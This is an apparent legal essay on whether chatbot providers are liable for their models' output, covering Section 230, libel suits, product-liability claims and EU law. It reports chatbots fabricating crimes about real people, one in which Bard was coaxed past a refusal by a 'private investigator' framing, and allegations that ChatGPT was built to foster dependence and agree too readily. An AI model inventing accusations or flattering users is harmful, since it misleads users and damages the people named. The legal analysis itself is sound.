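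In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said scammers had used a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative. An advertiser gives the tool a message, such as a promise of enormous weekly returns, and it produces many versions, adding its own text and images. Meta argued that the scammers were the authors. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without them, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta." He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

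The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements widely, but did not allege that Meta's AI had written any of them. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, while Meta had supplied neutral tools for distribution. So two groups of plaintiffs with nearly the same story got opposite rulings on the same day, depending on whether they accused Meta of writing the advertisements or only of promoting them.

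In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 statute that bars many state-law fraud suits about share purchases. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to make the false statements. But that allegation brought their case under the 1998 statute, because it made the case about false statements that led people to buy securities. In July another judge of the same court dismissed *Daigneau* and *Irving* for the same reason.

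The March reasoning may still persuade other judges, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the ruling binds no other court and that Seeborg took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, without making findings about what the tool had actually written. If other courts follow the ruling, it could matter a good deal to advertising. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the same law firm, explain that someone suing a platform over a customer's false advertising normally has to show that the platform knew about it. If the platform counts as the creator, the plaintiff might only have to show that its tool generated the advertisement.

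None of these cases involved a chatbot, so applying them to one is an inference. The inference is easy in one respect, because the chatbot provider's share of the wrong is larger than Meta's was in *Bouck*. There, scammers supplied the fraudulent message and Meta's tool embellished it, whereas the user who asked about the neighbour supplied no accusation. But Meta sold the advertisements and showed them to the public. A judge might be more reluctant to call a company the author of a private answer to one person, although the statute draws no such distinction.

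Courts have granted immunity more readily when software only sorts or removes what users write. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), also in northern California, the plaintiff argued that X had lost its immunity by using AI to moderate content. The court found no authority for that argument, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A chatbot provider that closed an account after a filter caught the plan for Saturday could probably rely on *Ryan*, but it could not do so for the sentence about arson, because its own model wrote it.

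Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendation feeds. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a feed that had shown a child a video of a "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they faint. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court had suggested in *Moody*, then it is not someone else's information and Section 230 does not cover it. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts this ruling with *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms are protected editorial functions and warned that ruling otherwise would create practically unlimited liability.

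A chatbot provider has reason to worry about *Anderson* even if *Patterson* is right about feeds. Providers that invoke the First Amendment to resist regulation want courts to treat a model's replies as the company's own speech. They would then have trouble arguing, when the neighbour sues, that the replies are information from another provider. It may be possible to hold both positions, since newspapers have free-speech rights in choosing which of other people's letters to print, but it is harder when no one else wrote the reply.

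The chatbot suits have mostly avoided Section 230. Character.AI did not plead it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and one person interviewed by Fortune (2025) took that as a sign that companies doubt the defence. That is a reasonable guess, but lawyers can omit an argument for many reasons. Quinn Emanuel notes that plaintiffs tend to frame their claims around a chatbot's design, which makes the statute less relevant.

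Litigation over Grok, xAI's chatbot, may force courts to decide whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own replies. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexual images of minors, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that it was undecided whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it. Two months later, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thought the case could test the statute's boundaries. Women are also suing over sexual deepfakes in a separate class action, which a California federal judge refused to pause or move to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

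xAI's position is slightly better in these cases than in the neighbour's, because a user chose the photograph and asked for the image, and so contributed a good part of the wrong. But the user of Advantage+ Creative did too. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still called it an issue of first impression whether Section 230 covers products that evaluate, transform or summarise content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company seeks early dismissal.

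### Would immunity be right?

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House, has rejected immunity for ChatGPT's output. He argues that the statute protects a service only if it did not help create the content, and ChatGPT creates content. Wyden agrees. Their view is some evidence of what the law was meant to do, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, and Congress was not thinking about language models in 1996.

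Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in February 2023, at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch said that AI can write poetry and polemics, and that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so is not protected. He was setting up a question about YouTube and immediately added "let's assume that's right." People often quote the remark as if it were a holding, but the Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

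Gorsuch's list of verbs comes from the statute, and providers can use it too. If a protected service may "digest" content, a provider can argue that Congress meant to protect summaries of newspaper articles. This is a good argument for faithful summaries, but it does not apply to the arson claim, because the system had no arson story to digest.

The broadest argument for protection, which Jess Miers made in Techdirt in 2023, is that a language model's output always derives from other people's information. The model learned from text that third parties wrote, it often draws on pages that third parties published, and it responds to what a user typed. On this view, a chatbot's reply is a more elaborate version of the search snippet in *O'Kroley*, and courts have never denied protection because software assembled the text.

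Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers that companies sell chatbots because they create new text, and that a chatbot that only copied websites would be of little use to anyone with a search engine. Baughman argues that the "remix" defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot published it. Baughman also cites Eugene Volokh's reply that all speakers rearrange words they have met before. A novelist learned English from other people but is still the author of the novel. Volokh's point seems right, and it rebuts the idea that training data alone could make a chatbot's sentence somebody else's.

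Baughman's test may be difficult to apply, though. A plaintiff would find it nearly impossible to prove that a rumour never appeared anywhere in the enormous training text, which the provider holds. Much would depend on who has the burden of proof. Section 230 is a defence, and under the Massachusetts version of the test the defendant must show that another provider supplied the information. If courts apply that strictly to chatbots, a company that cannot find the source of the arson story would lose Section 230's protection.

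The argument from the user's prompt is stronger in some cases than others. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley asked Google's Bard, an earlier chatbot, what Henderson was accused of, and it declined to answer. When they began the same question with an instruction to be a great private investigator, Bard produced detailed accounts of academic misconduct, including investigations that never happened and quotations that Henderson never gave. The user was plainly looking for damaging claims but supplied none of them. Because the statute treats anyone responsible "in part" for content as a provider of that content, the user's contribution doesn't excuse Google's.

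Other defenders of immunity are less concerned with authorship than with the effects of removing immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major appeals ruling on Section 230, the Fourth Circuit reasoned that a service with millions of users could not screen every message, and that the threat of liability would push it to restrict what people could post. A chatbot provider could make a similar argument about its replies. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet Beyond Section 230*, an article in a Harvard law journal, predicts that courts will deny protection to AI systems that materially contribute to content, and that the added legal risk will hold back the growth of generative AI online.

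Part of the danger is the cost of being sued at all, which a recent ruling has raised. In *California v. Meta*, in August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company which loses its Section 230 argument at the start of a case cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services large and small will now find it harder to end such lawsuits early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that avoiding litigation was Section 230's main benefit. An arguable claim to immunity is therefore worth less to a chatbot start-up in California than it was a year ago, because one unfavourable ruling could mean years of litigation before an appeals court reviews it.

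Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley acknowledge that a company afraid of libel suits could train its model to write only pleasant things about people, which is much easier than training it to be accurate. The model would stop inventing crimes by people's neighbours, but it would also leave out the real crimes of historical figures. The three still oppose blanket immunity, and would prefer the law to reward companies that invest in making their models more reliable.

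It also seems odd to call Section 230 essential to chatbots, since the industry has grown enormous without a settled answer on whether the law protects their replies. A provider that loses immunity has not necessarily lost the case, as the *Bouck* plaintiffs discovered in June. Current law is probably best read narrowly, so that a provider is immune for what it accurately passes on but has to defend what its system adds.

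### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed a replacement.

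Lawyers can use the bill on either side. Its sponsors presented it as a clarification that Section 230 never covered generative AI, but Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley remark that the decision to introduce it suggests the statute might. The bill's wording was broader than its purpose. A social network that used a language model to translate a user's post might have lost its protection for a libel that the user wrote and the model translated faithfully, which is a worse result than *Roommates.com* would give.

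Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, which limits how states can regulate chatbot companies. A state legislature can create new duties for these companies, but if a federal court decided that a model's replies were another provider's information, the state could not hold the company liable as the publisher of those replies.

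## Is the provider liable as publisher or as manufacturer for what its model says?

Even where Section 230 does not protect a provider, the neighbour still has to prove that the provider committed a legal wrong. Some claimants sue for defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation, and treat the provider as the publisher of the reply. Others call the chatbot a defective product and treat the provider as its manufacturer. Defamation is the natural choice for the neighbour, whose only loss so far is a damaged reputation.

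### What a libel claimant has to prove

An American libel claimant must show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant, that it reached at least one other person, and that the defendant was at fault. Some claimants must also prove a loss. Judges developed these rules for people and newspapers, and several of them are hard to apply to a chatbot's reply.

Publication is the easiest element to show, because one reader is enough and the user read the arson claim. If the neighbour had typed the question and nobody else had seen the answer, the suit would fail. Evidence of what the chatbot wrote is harder to get. Anyone can buy a copy of a newspaper, but the neighbour cannot see a stranger's chat, and asking the chatbot the same question may produce a different answer.

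The statement must also be about the claimant. This is easy to show when the chatbot gives a name and a street, but harder when people have the same or similar names. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the plaintiff alleged that Bing had merged documents about two men with similar names and so attributed the other man's terrorism conviction to him. The chatbot might similarly have confused the neighbour with someone in a court listing. A judge sent *Battle* to private arbitration in 2024, so the case did not settle any question of libel law.

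Disclaimers make it harder for a plaintiff to show that a chatbot's reply is a statement of fact. A defamation claim fails if a reasonable reader would not take the words as fact, and almost every chatbot carries a warning that it makes mistakes.

The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person like the neighbour usually has to prove only negligence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the state of mind that matters is the company's, not the AI's. No employee had any thoughts about the neighbour.

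Claimants have to prove less under Canadian law. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009) requires them to show only that the words were defamatory, referred to them and reached someone else. The court then presumes that the words were false and caused damage, and the defendant has to prove that they were true or establish another defence. One defence protects responsible communication on matters of public interest, but it depends largely on what the defendant did to check the story. A provider whose software invented the story and sent it within seconds could show little checking.

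### Warnings and fault in the American cases

OpenAI won the first American libel case over a chatbot to reach a judgment. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the chatbot replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

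In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Walters on every major point. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and did not believe the reply. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint, as the think tank AEI recounts, so a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and offered no expert to counter OpenAI's, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. The judge refused to call OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a product it knew could err, since that would make it liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters also conceded that the reply had caused no actual damage.

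The ruling is weaker authority than its result suggests, because Walters had a poor case. A user who knew nothing about the neighbour and became angry enough to plan an attack is a very different reader from Riehl. The court's reasoning about care is more useful to providers. According to Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court would judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard.

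Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims by its chatbot, including that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 replies, which included invented accusations of sexual assault and a shooting, and an invented criminal record.

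In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (July 24, 2026), Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia judge in that case ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. The Delaware court did not yet know what warnings Google had shown, or to whom. Delaware law also does not require a claimant to prove that the reader believed the statement. Google conceded for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

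Some of the evidence that Adams let through looks weak. Starbuck's main evidence that the false statements were widely published is a reply from Google's own chatbot, which put the number of users who had received false statements about Starbuck at 2,843,917. The chatbot also supposedly produced a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its word. That objection seems sensible, since a model has no obvious source for either claim. But Delaware's test at this stage is whether a claim is possible, and Adams left the point for later.

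The stronger part of the case is that Starbuck had complained. Google's legal department received letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 replies came after them. A public figure suing a company must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. At a newspaper, those people would be the reporter and the editor. No one has that role in a chatbot's reply, but once a complaint arrives, someone at the company knows about the problem. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers who received Starbuck's letters fell outside the group responsible.

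A federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar case continue in September 2026. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued that the summaries are starting points for research and carry a warning that AI "may include mistakes." The judge found that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 and that false summaries continued until late September 2026. Like Starbuck, Keene must prove actual malice, so the complaints made to Google are central.

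If judges accept this theory, a provider will be fairly safe from libel claims by public figures until somebody complains, much like a bookshop or a European web host. Unlike a host, though, the provider can't respond to a complaint by deleting a page, and the model may repeat the accusation in new words or replace it with a different one, as Starbuck says happened. The provider can block a name altogether. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT would not write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been convicted of bribery. Blocking his name prevents the libel but also stops the chatbot from saying anything true about him.

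Someone who isn't famous has an easier claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says it noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024 and learned that they had seen Google search results stating that the state attorney general had sued it. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that no such suit existed. The company alleges in its complaint that none of the pages Google cited contained the statement. One customer allegedly withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the error.

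The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the plaintiff seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota state courts, where it began, because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. If the case reaches a jury, it will test what a reasonably careful company does to stop its model inventing lawsuits, a question on which there was no evidence in Walters. One plausible answer is to have software check whether a cited page supports the sentence above it, which would also have caught the arson claim.

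Some disputed replies misreport real events. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X in 2026 over AI summaries of a case brought against him by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, over an offering of crypto tokens. The regulator accused Grybniak of fraud, but the court found only a failure to register the offering, and Grybniak settled without admitting anything. The summaries stated that the court had found fraud or deception. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth libel claims over AI output in American courts and notes that newspapers face this kind of complaint all the time. Existing law handles such complaints well enough, because a judge can compare the summary with the court record.

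Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* judged early results favourable to developers. That was fair when *Walters* was the main ruling, but it is less so after the Delaware and Illinois decisions. Still, both decisions concerned only whether a case could continue, and neither plaintiff has won any money.

### A fiddler and an airline in Canada

Canada's best-known claim ended before a court could decide it. In December 2025, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google AI Overview listed sexual offences MacIsaac had never committed. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled a concert after seeing the summary, and later apologised. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports MacIsaac's argument that Google should not be treated more leniently because software made the accusation instead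 of a human spokesperson.

The case looked strong on the elements in *Grant v. Torstar*, because the reader was a third party who believed the summary and acted on it. But MacIsaac discontinued the $1.5 million suit on July 29, 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026), and the notice gave no reason.

The Canadian ruling that lawyers cite most often on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022 when Air Canada's website chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after the trip, and it refused to refund the difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

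Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, in which, unlike in defamation, the victim is the person who received the false statement. They must show that the speaker owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

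Air Canada also suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars a similar defense, in which a defendant that developed or used an AI argues that the system caused the harm autonomously.

*Moffatt* binds no other court, and the chatbot probably wasn't a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. It is still a good guide for businesses whose website assistants answer questions about their own services. The estate agent from the earlier example would probably be liable for a false statement about its fees, whichever company had trained the model. The provider of a general chatbot may not owe the same duty to a stranger who asks about tax or medicine, and a user who has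 seen its warnings may find it harder to show that relying on the answer was reasonable.

### German orders and European data protection

German courts have ruled faster, partly because German law lets a claimant get an order to stop a false statement without proving that the defendant was careless. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after Grok wrote on X that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared on an account the company ran. Grok had posted in public, so the order doesn't settle much about private chats.

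On May 28, 2026, the regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. Searches for the companies that sued had produced a summary that tied them to a fraud scheme, listed the scheme's supposed characteristics and advised readers what to do. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that Google's system had combined several sources into a structure that none of them had, and had given its own answer instead of a list of results. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected that defence and called the summary "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content," according to Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle. Each violation of the order carries a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

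The Munich court reasoned differently from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled in 2013 on Google autocomplete suggestions that put "Scientology" and "fraud" beside a businessman's name. The Federal Court held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google generally became liable only once someone told it about the problem. The companies in Munich would probably have won under that rule too, since a search after their formal warning still produced much the same summary. Direct liability matters more to someone like the neighbour, who may not hear about the accusation until after it has done its damage. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

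Europeans can also complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In March 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

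Holmen would have struggled to sue for libel, which requires that someone else see the false statement, because he had typed the question himself. The GDPR has no such requirement. Complaining is free, and a regulator can order corrections and impose large fines. But it is unclear what a correction would involve. In a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had answered that it could block information about the person but could not correct it. OpenAI said the answer about Holmen came from a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search. Web search may well help, but it does not remove whatever the model has learned.

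### The chatbot as a defective product

Libel law does little to help a family whose child died after months of conversation with a chatbot, because nobody's reputation is at stake and the replies may not contain any false statement of fact. These families have mostly sued under product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by their defective products. In American law this liability is often strict, so the claimant must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless.

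Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, reasoning that strict liability for content would discourage people from sharing ideas. But the judges accepted that an aircraft navigation chart can be a product, because pilots use it like a compass. They also remarked that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot that says a poisonous mushroom is edible gives the same kind of information as the encyclopedia, but it produces that information by running software.

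*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had business ties to it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

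Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, because users have a right to receive speech whoever or whatever produced it. American courts had thrown out comparable cases before. In 1988 a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were.

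Judge Conway declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, but she did not rule that it is unprotected. The argument that users have a right to receive that output is serious. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail from abroad that the government classed as communist propaganda. It relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the mail and did not ask whether the foreign senders had any. People use chatbots to learn and argue, and a government that could ban answers on a subject because no human had written them would have great control over what people read. But constitutional protection has usually started with someone who has something to say. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the messages that Setzer received, and the doubt that Justice Barrett raised in *Moody* about automated moderation applies here with more force. Courts could also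 protect the content of chatbot replies from censorship while still holding a company liable for giving a child an app with no age check, which is roughly where Conway's distinction leads.

Whether a chatbot's replies count as speech matters more in product cases than in libel cases. Libel law contains limits that the Supreme Court designed to protect speech, above all the actual malice requirement. If courts decided that replies were not speech, Starbuck might be able to argue that *Sullivan* does not protect Google. Product liability has no such limits, so a company that persuades a court that its replies are speech could defeat a claim about their content, as Osbourne's record company did with his song.

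No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, on terms they did not publish.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, applied the same theory to a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT about suicide over several months. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to foster dependence and agree too readily with users, shortened its safety testing, and did not stop the conversations even though its systems had flagged many of Adam's messages. That last allegation relies on the filters described earlier. If a filter detects danger and the chat continues, a claimant has good evidence that the company could have intervened.

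In California, the Raines can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. They also pleaded failure to warn and negligence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It blamed misuse, pointed to terms barring minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Causation may well be the hardest part of the family's case, because a company can usually argue that a suicide had many causes, and the chat log gives much less evidence of what would have happened without the conversation than of the conversation itself.

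In Canada outside Quebec, a person injured by a product generally has to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, so calling a chatbot a product does little to help claimants. The suits over the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, mostly concern a different issue, the failure to warn the police.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has settled by legislation the question that Conway had to work out from old cases. Its 2024 *Product Liability Directive* defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, and the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A chatbot already on the market by then could be covered if a later update changes it substantially.

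Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take account of the product's ability to keep learning. The directive also eases the burden of proof, which would help the Raines if they were suing in Europe. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or causation if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

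Companies keep some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may remove that one. They cannot exclude liability in their terms of service, and the preamble states that a warning cannot make a defective product safe. A chatbot's usual notice that it can make mistakes would therefore help a provider much less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

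The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover a damaged reputation, and its preamble also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy. While the accusation only loses the neighbour friends, the neighbour has no claim under the directive. If the user carries out the attack on Saturday, the neighbour has an injury the directive covers and can sue without ever having used the chatbot. The provider could not reduce its liability by pointing to the user's crime, as long as the neighbour proved that a defect in the chatbot was also a cause.

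The provider would then argue that an invented arson charge isn't a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example.

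A chatbot's reply is information, but a chatbot is built to produce the sentences itself, whereas an e-book reader only displays what an author wrote. It is therefore reasonable to call a dangerous fabrication a failure of the software. Claims like the Raines', about design features and missing safeguards, avoid most of the difficulty of classifying the reply. For claims based on one false sentence, European courts will have to decide how much of the newspaper's protection a provider keeps when no person wrote the text.

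## How does EU law classify a chatbot?

If the neighbour sued in Europe, the provider would look to the DSA for protection. The DSA protects three kinds of technical service from liability for what their users supply, and separately gives safety duties to online platforms and online search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, classed ChatGPT as one of the largest search engines. This will give OpenAI new duties, but it does not establish that any of the liability protections cover what ChatGPT writes.

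### Conduits, caches and hosts

The exemptions from liability are in Articles 4 to 6. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services* reproduces these articles with the parts of the preamble that explain them. Article 4 covers a "mere conduit," such as a company that sells internet access. The provider is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information.

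Article 5 covers caching, such as when a network keeps a temporary copy of a web page so that it loads faster for the next person who requests it. The network must not modify the copy, and must delete it quickly on learning that the original has been removed. Article 6 covers hosting, meaning storage at a user's request, and protects a host unless it knows of illegal material and fails to act quickly. In a claim for damages, the host also counts as knowing if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

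All three articles apply only to information that a user has provided. They only remove liability, so the neighbour would still need a claim under national law. A court can still order a protected provider to end an infringement.

Article 8, which Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* groups with the liability exemptions, forbids governments to require intermediaries to monitor everything they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Article 7 protects companies that look voluntarily. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* traces that protection to earlier court rulings, which had left hosts unsure whether they might lose their exemption by investigating their own services. So a chatbot provider that counts as an intermediary may filter every prompt, but a member state may not order it to search all of them for illegal activity.

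### Neutral and active services

Those earlier rulings came from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which reads a further condition into the hosting shield. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton complained that Google let advertisers, including sellers of imitation bags, pay to appear when people searched for its trademarks. The Court held that Google could be a host only if its role was neutral, "merely technical, automatic and passive," so that it had no knowledge of or control over what it stored. Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not make Google's role active, but any part it played in writing the advertisements would be relevant.

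In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court decided that a marketplace takes an active role when it helps sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promotes those offers. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* treats these two cases as the core of a well-established line of case law. The Court was more generous to platforms in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned pirated music and books. It held that indexing uploads, offering a search box and recommending videos did not by themselves show that a platform knew of particular illegal files. EU lawmakers included both ideas in the DSA's preamble.

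In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court held that a site cannot use a host's liability shield to escape its duties under the GDPR. An anonymous user of a Romanian classified-ads site had posted a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would normally satisfy Article 6, but other sites had already copied it. The Court found that the site shared responsibility for personal data in its advertisements, and that it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked who was posting them before publishing. A chatbot provider that qualified as a host would therefore still have to answer a privacy complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's.

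### The stored prompt and the generated reply

The Digital Services Act's liability exemptions for conduits (Article 4) and caches (Article 5) don't cover a chatbot provider's handling of prompts or replies. The provider is the prompt's destination, so it isn't carrying the prompt to anyone else, and it writes the reply, which neither a conduit nor a cache may do. The remaining exemption is for hosting.

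There is a fair case that the hosting shield covers prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that users implicitly ask for storage, and add that people reopen, continue and share old chats. They are responding to Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that users of language models request information and can hardly be said to provide it. That description reasonably fits a short question about a neighbour, but a user who pastes in a ten-page dossier on the neighbour has provided a lot of information.

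The hosting exemption matters little while a prompt stays private, because nobody else reads it, but it matters more for custom GPTs, which their makers can offer to everyone. If a user published a custom GPT whose stored instructions called a neighbour an arsonist, OpenAI would be the host of those instructions. It would be protected from liability until it learned of the accusation, and could lose that protection if it then left the instructions up.

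A host that learns of illegal content must remove it or block access to it. If a user tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt a neighbour on Saturday, deleting the plan protects nobody, because only the user could see it. The DSA's separate duty on hosts to report threats to life is more relevant.

Replies have a much weaker claim to protection because the user did not provide them. The preamble also excludes information that comes from the intermediary itself, and even Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's output does not meet the definition. So Article 6 does not protect the invented arson charge.

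The law is less clear on the accurate sentence about the fence. Section 230 would probably cover it, but the DSA protects a provider only for information that comes from a user of its service, and the newspaper was not using ChatGPT in any ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that a website is also a user if it lets a search engine include its pages. If that argument fails, a provider could have less protection in Europe than in the United States for an accurate quotation, although accurate quotations are usually lawful anyway.

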